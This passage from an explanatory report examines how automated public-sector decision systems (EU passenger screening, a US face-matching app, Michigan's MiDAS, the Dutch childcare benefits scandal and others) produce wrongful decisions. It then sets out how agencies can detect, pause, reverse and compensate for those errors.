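- If the officer and the software disagree, the police or other authority must give preference to the officer's finding.

The court also ruled that the preset criteria must take account of evidence both for and against a passenger, and that staff must revise the criteria regularly to reduce false matches. Passenger units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human review. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work so that they can decide whether to go to court, although the authorities don't have to reveal the criteria themselves at that stage.

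These rules are much more specific than a general duty to involve a human, because they set out what the officer must look for and whose answer counts. But Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court didn't say how many false matches would make a system disproportionate. If software flagged 99 innocent people for every real suspect, a country could still argue that its reviewers would clear them, even though an officer would have examined the travel plans of all 99.

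### Face matching on an American officer's phone

American immigration officers have used the Mobile Fortify app since 2025. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government photographs, including those taken at border crossings. It returns possible names and immigration details within seconds. The officer may be in a street with the person already in handcuffs, with far less time to check the result than a passenger unit has.

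The best documented error comes from Oregon. In court testimony reported by the technology news site 404 Media in January 2026, a border official described using the app on a detained woman. It returned a different name for each of two photographs, and both names were wrong. The second photograph was a useful test because two different names for one person prove that at least one is wrong. Matching names would have been weaker evidence that the app was right, since it can confuse someone with the same lookalike twice.

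The Department of Homeland Security defends the app as a lawful tool that helps officers verify identity and immigration status. It says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration datasets. The threshold needed depends on the number of photographs, which 404 Media has put at 200 million.

The National Physical Laboratory assumed in its Corsight tests that false alerts rise in proportion to the size of the list. If so, a threshold that gives one false alert per 20,000 faces with a list of 18,000 would give more than one for every two faces with a list of 200 million. A threshold that works well for a police watchlist could therefore be much too low for a search of this size. This isn't an estimate of the American app's error rate, because the app uses different software and closer photographs.

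The department and its critics also disagree about what an officer should do after a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that immigration officials had described a match as a "definitive" finding about a person's status. He said they had told the committee that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship. Ignoring that evidence would be hard to reconcile with the department's ban on arrests based solely on AI outputs, although its chief AI officer can now waive the ban.

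If Thompson's account is right, the app's result overrides other evidence, which is the opposite of the rule the EU court set for passenger records. Officers have reason to check a birth certificate, since it can be forged or belong to someone else. But it is independent of the photograph, and an officer who disregards it loses the best chance of discovering a false match before an arrest.

One case can't show how often the app is wrong. An Illinois lawsuit filed in January 2026 put the number of uses at more than 100,000. Even if only one search in 1,000 returned a wrong name, the app would have misidentified about 100 people. The department could measure the error rate by comparing a random sample of matches with fingerprints taken later, including matches for people whom officers released as well as those they detained.

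### The cases side by side

The time to discovery depends on who has to discover the mistake. A family at a ration shop knows about it immediately, but the officials who could change the rule may not learn of it for months. The table gives the time until the responsible organisation knew, or could have known, and also the time until it acted where the two differ.

| Case | Review window | Number affected by one fault | Time to discovery | Fallback available |
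|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Weeks or months; many of the supposed debts were already years old | More than 400,000 people | Lawyers warned before the launch; the scheme ran for over four more years | Old payslips or an appeal, which corrected one debt at a time |
| UK child benefit | None for the family; HMRC could have waited a month | About 14,400 eligible families | About ten weeks, then two more before suspensions stopped | Written proof; from late October 2025, a telephone call |
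| Indian ration shops | Seconds at the reader | One household per failed match; many more when officials cut supplies or cancel cards | Immediate for the household; often months for officials | Another finger or relative, a phone code, or the dealer's exception register |
| EU passenger records | From up to two days before departure until arrival | One passenger for a mistaken name; everyone who fits a badly chosen criterion | Usually before arrival, if the reviewer recognises the error | Individual review, then questions on arrival and a court challenge |
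| US handheld app | Seconds or minutes | One person per wrong match; potentially every search if the threshold is too low | During the stop if officers check other evidence; otherwise perhaps not until a hearing | Identity documents and fingerprints, if officers accept them |

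## Correcting a wrong decision after it has taken effect

A good fallback stops an error immediately. Without one, the organisation has to undo the decision later, which involves more than cancelling it.

### Eight steps

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency's software confuses two women with the same name and decides that one of them hid a job. The agency demands £3,000 from her and takes £150 a month from her wages.

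| Step | What the agency should do | Who should start it | What fails if she has to start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discover the error | Check the employer's payroll record | Any employee who sees a reason for doubt, or an auditor | She may not know that the agency has confused her with someone else |
| 2. End its effect | Stop the deductions that day | The employee who has the evidence | She loses £150 a month while she looks for an adviser |
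| 3. Tell her | Explain what has stopped and what happens next | The same employee | She may borrow money to pay a debt she doesn't owe |
| 4. Reverse the decision | Cancel the debt and any penalty | An official with the authority to do so | She may miss the deadline for an appeal |
| 5. Correct every copy | Notify her employer, the debt collector and other agencies | The agency, which knows where it sent the data | She can't know who has a copy |
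| 6. Compensate | Refund the money with interest, then ask about other losses | The agency | Anyone who doesn't file a claim gets nothing |
| 7. Find others | Search for other people with shared names | The manager responsible for the system | She can't see anyone else's file |
| 8. Repair the cause | Make the software compare dates of birth as well | The same manager | She has no power to change the software |

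Stopping a decision's effect comes before reversing the decision because it requires less proof. An employee with good reason to doubt a debt can stop the deductions immediately, while an official may need a week to get the payroll record and cancel the debt properly.

Agencies can easily overlook the fifth step. If the debt collector still has the old file, it may demand the £3,000 again next year, and the woman will have to prove her case a second time.

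The last two steps shouldn't be left until the others are finished. If the first check suggests that the fault affects other people, the manager should pause the system before it produces another batch.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied mostly on a computer system called MiDAS to decide who had claimed benefits fraudulently. According to Michigan Public (2017), people faced penalties, wage deductions and the loss of tax refunds before the state admitted it was wrong.

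The agency first reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 (93%) of the reviewed cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a review of the rest.

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed the cases of people who had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. It published the full results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017).

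| How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

Investigators may have caught some of the computer's mistakes, but they may also have received different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped. The agency later reversed nearly half of the findings that investigators had handled.

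Reversing a fraud finding didn't always clear the whole debt. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. They could still owe the overpayment, but not the fraud penalty. In other cases, employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people hadn't earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. Robodebt's income averaging led to much the same error.

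The agency promised $20.8 million in refunds, or about $470 for each reversed finding. The average may be low because many people hadn't yet paid the penalty. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, told Michigan Public (2017) that the refunds were "a drop in the bucket", citing the state's audited accounts.

Compensation took much longer than refunds. Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle the class action *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced the court's final approval on 29 January 2024, with payments to follow within weeks. Someone the system accused in October 2013 could therefore have waited nearly four years for a refund and more than ten for compensation.

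The agency looked for wrong findings itself in 2017, so even people who had never complained could get refunds. To share in the settlement, however, people had to submit a registration form by 5 April 2023 and a claim form by 14 April, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023).

The claimants' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, says in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that just over 3,000 people share the money. The agency had reversed almost 44,000 findings. Missed deadlines don't explain the whole difference, because a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court also reduced the number of people who could claim (State of Michigan, 2022).

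### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare benefits. A risk-scoring model selected some of the claims that officials checked. Better software alone would not have prevented the scandal, because the officials also applied the rules so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

The Dutch government has been compensating parents since 2020. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) published its figures for the end of 2025 in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

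| Position on 31 December 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Parents who had applied | 69,577 |
| Parents the government had recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award after the full assessment | €40,418 |
| Objections to decisions on compensation and related matters | 19,903 |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |

Parents had to apply by the end of 2023. Officials gave each case a quick first check and then a full assessment, in which they reviewed the records year by year and asked for the parent's account. By the end of 2022, 59,400 parents had applied, and officials had finished with about 20,400 of them. They needed three more years to get through nearly all the others.

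Besides repaying the benefits, the government awards 25% of the amount a parent wrongly lost. It adds €500 for every six months from the first adverse notice to the decision on compensation, or €10,000 for ten years. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. About 61% received only this minimum, so another year's delay probably added nothing to most of their awards, and the payment for lost time gave officials little financial reason to hurry.

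Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, can claim for additional damage. About 9,000 of them were waiting for a commission to calculate their actual losses, and at its pace they would have waited another 15 years, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a Dutch government announcement. An advisory commission had proposed replacing most individual calculations with fixed amounts for each type of loss. The government set up two routes that use the same amounts: an online service called MijnHerstel, and a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), where parents tell their story to someone.

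Fixed amounts save time because officials don't have to prove what every job or house was worth, but they give some people too little and others too much. Parents with high medical costs or a lasting loss of income can still ask for an individual calculation, though the result may be lower than the fixed amount.

The number of claims had passed 20,000 by June 2026, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. About 3,300 parents had received compensation for additional damage by March. In the latest progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the government said settlements through MijnHerstel were speeding up.

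SGH was completing about 300 applications a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At that pace, it would fall about 5,600 applications short by the end of 2027, the government's deadline for making every eligible parent an offer. The minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, set up a task force to speed up the work. A month later, Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reported that the government was expected to miss the deadline.

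The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, or about €258,000 for each recognised parent, according to its answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Awards after the full assessment add up to only about €1.8 billion. The budget also has to cover additional damage, families' debts, payments to children and former partners, support from local councils and administration.

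### What an organisation can restore

| Harm | What the organisation can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money | Refund it with interest and pay off debts that the loss caused | The time the person lived without it |
| Lost access | Reopen the account or reinstate the benefit | Appointments, journeys and purchases the person missed |
| A false record | Correct every copy | Decisions that others have already based on it |
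| Detention | Release the person and pay compensation | The time in custody, such as Jalil Richardson's 86 days |
| A lost home or job | Pay compensation and help the person find another | The years in between, and often the original home or job |
| Separation from children | Support contact and ask a court to reconsider the placement | The part of childhood that they spent apart |

Money, access and records are easier to restore, as long as the person has lost nothing else. If a wrong deduction continues long enough, the person may fall behind on rent and lose their home. In the model of expected harm, daily harm r then turns into permanent harm f, so correcting the error after a week may prevent losses that a refund after a year could not repair.

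*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes how one Dutch family's losses spread in this way. The tax authority demanded, withheld or offset more than €200,000 of the mother's benefits over eight benefit years, though some of its demands were justified. It also deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare benefits. From 2017 to 2022 it seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She said she lost her home twice because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this.

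She eventually received €197,092 and said that all of it went on debts. Her three children received between €6,000 and €8,000 each under a separate scheme. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the state must also compensate them for the harm they suffered, because officials should have foreseen the effect on the whole family. The court described the case as exceptional, so other children can't automatically claim. They would have to show that the state failed to take proper care of their interests and identify which of their problems came from the scandal.

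Separation from children is even harder to put right. In September 2026, the government was still working on measures for young people who had been living away from home after the authorities intervened in families harmed by the scandal (1848.nl, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, 2026). Even if officials could prove that the false debts led to a placement, a child who has spent years with another family may be unable or unwilling to return.

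A false accusation can also lead to a criminal record. Lord told Michigan Public (2017) that some people in Michigan had lost their homes and others had pleaded guilty to crimes they hadn't committed. The state dropped charges against 186 people in 2017. If someone had already pleaded guilty, an agency's letter cancelling the fraud finding wouldn't erase the conviction. Erasing it would require a court's decision.

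### Why appeal figures mislead

A low appeal rate does not show that decisions were correct. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, about 7% of all the cases. When the agency checked the other 93%, it reversed 70% of them.

The success rate of appeals would have been misleading too. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. That figure covers all kinds of cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the 70%, but it would have been a poor estimate of how many fraud findings were wrong. The agency pointed out that people often present new facts at a hearing, so a reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was unreasonable.

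People might not appeal because the letter went to an old address, they don't understand it, or they assume the computer is right. Others don't have time or can't afford an adviser. Some start an appeal and give up, while some people with weak cases appeal because they have nothing to lose. The people who reach a hearing are therefore not a random sample, and their success rate can be higher or lower than the error rate across all decisions.

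The Dutch figures help show how much it matters whether people persist. About 34,500 parents continued to the full assessment after the quick first check hadn't recognised them as victims, and 14,740 of them (43%) succeeded. Another 5,286 withdrew after the first check. If 43% of those parents had also been victims, about 2,300 people would have missed out on at least €30,000 each. The real number may be much lower, since people who knew they had no case had more reason to withdraw.

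Even a complete count of finished objections can be hard to interpret. The finance ministry upheld 21% of the objections it decided and partly upheld another 16%, but nearly half of the 11,200 finished objections ended without a decision because the parent withdrew or settled. The share of all finished objections that succeeded was therefore between about a fifth, if none of those parents gained anything, and about two-thirds, if they all did. Settlements were common by late 2025, with 780 in the last four months of the year, so the official percentages probably understate how often objecting helped.

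Fewer objections don't necessarily mean better decisions. In the year to mid-2024, 24% of parents objected to their full assessment. That share fell to 17% in the following year, then rose to 18% in the third quarter of 2025. The ministry had tried to prevent objections by improving its process, but parents may also have been too tired to continue. Only a check of decisions that nobody challenged could distinguish between these explanations.

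An agency can run that check every month on a random sample of unchallenged decisions, just as it would sample a batch before release. It should then correct any errors it finds, without requiring anyone to appeal, and look for a shared cause.

### Pausing the effect during an appeal

Suppose 1,000 people appeal against debts of £600 each, and the agency deducts £100 a month from each of them during the six months it takes to decide. If 400 of them win, the agency has taken £240,000 from people who owed nothing.

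If the agency pauses the deductions instead, it collects the other 600 debts six months late. If 5% of the people who owe them can no longer pay, the agency loses £18,000. Some people may appeal just to delay payment, which the agency can limit by deciding obviously hopeless appeals first. The pause still seems worthwhile on these figures, because many of the 400 people would have struggled without the money.

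Michigan's agency agreed to pay $55 million to settle another class action, *Saunders*, over money it collected during the pandemic. According to Claim Depot's *State of Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency $55M Settlement for Improper Collection Claims*, the settlement class includes people from whom the agency collected money while their appeal was pending, people who tried to appeal but couldn't reach its services, and people whose appeals it processed late, never processed or deleted. The State of Michigan's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025) gives the date of the final hearing as April 2025.

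A rule that pauses collection once an appeal is registered would have protected only some of these people. The pause should start when someone first tries to dispute the decision, even by leaving a phone message, and the collection software should check for open disputes before every deduction.

### Restoring payment first

When staff discover a fault that affects a whole group, they can restore everyone's payments and investigate individual cases afterwards. Some people will receive money they aren't entitled to. The agency can limit this by restoring future payments first and checking large arrears before it pays them.

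The Dutch government used a version of this approach when it paid €30,000 to parents who passed the quick first check, without waiting for the full assessment. Many victims got money sooner, but the 14,740 parents who were recognised only after the full assessment had to wait. A quick check used this way should therefore be generous, and the stricter examination should come after payment.

Compensation can follow the same order, with refunds first and other losses second. An agency can refund the money it took without a claim form because it already knows how much it took from each person. People need to report other losses, such as losing a job or having to sell a car, because the agency has no record of them. If one form covered everything, people who only want their money back would have to wait while the agency handled the more complicated claims.

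### A staffed contact point

If a system can refuse a payment at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, someone with the authority to release it needs to be available at that hour. If staff can only take a message, a customer may reach the bank within a minute and still have no money until Monday.

A batch system needs most of its contact staff after the letters arrive. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 letters at once and 2,000 people call over the next three days, for ten minutes each. The agency would need 16 people answering calls for seven hours a day. If it sends 500 letters each working day for four weeks, three people could handle the average of 100 calls a day, although busy hours would require more. With the slower release, staff can also discover a fault from early calls before most of the letters have gone out.

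One office should be able to handle the whole problem. Dutch parents had to deal with a different desk for each part of their compensation, and the government admits in *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) that this was complicated. Some parents didn't want to sign a settlement for additional damage until officials had decided their objection to the full assessment, so a delay in deciding the objection also delayed the settlement.

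People may also prefer to talk to a person even when it takes longer. Parents can get an offer within a month through MijnHerstel, which is online, or in about three months through SGH, and four out of five choose SGH. Both use the same compensation rules. Parents may want someone to listen to what happened, or they may distrust another government website, so an online form can't fully replace a contact point.

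### Logs that let staff rebuild a decision

To correct an error, staff have to find out what the system did and why. For each decision, the log should contain:

- the data the system used, where it came from and when
- the version of the software, its rules and its threshold
- the output, and what the reviewer saw, checked and decided
- the letter or message that the person received
- every organisation that received the result
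- any later change, with the reason and the name of whoever made it.

Staff can use the software version to find everyone affected by the same fault. If an update on 3 March introduced a mistake, they can search for every decision the system made between that date and the repair. They can then check the list of recipients to see where to send corrections.

The person affected may need the same information to challenge the decision or claim compensation. In May 2026, the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the government because a parent who had asked for his file in 2021 never received it, despite several promises. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Ombudsman wil dat toeslagenouders beter geïnformeerd worden*, the compensation office stopped providing personal files in December 2024, three months before the government announced it. The ombudsman said parents and lawyers were still receiving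 important information late, incomplete or not at all.

An agency can test its logs before it needs them. Every few months, it could choose ten old decisions at random and ask an employee who didn't work on the system to recalculate each one and explain it in plain language. If the employee can't reproduce a result, the agency should improve the logs before it releases another batch.
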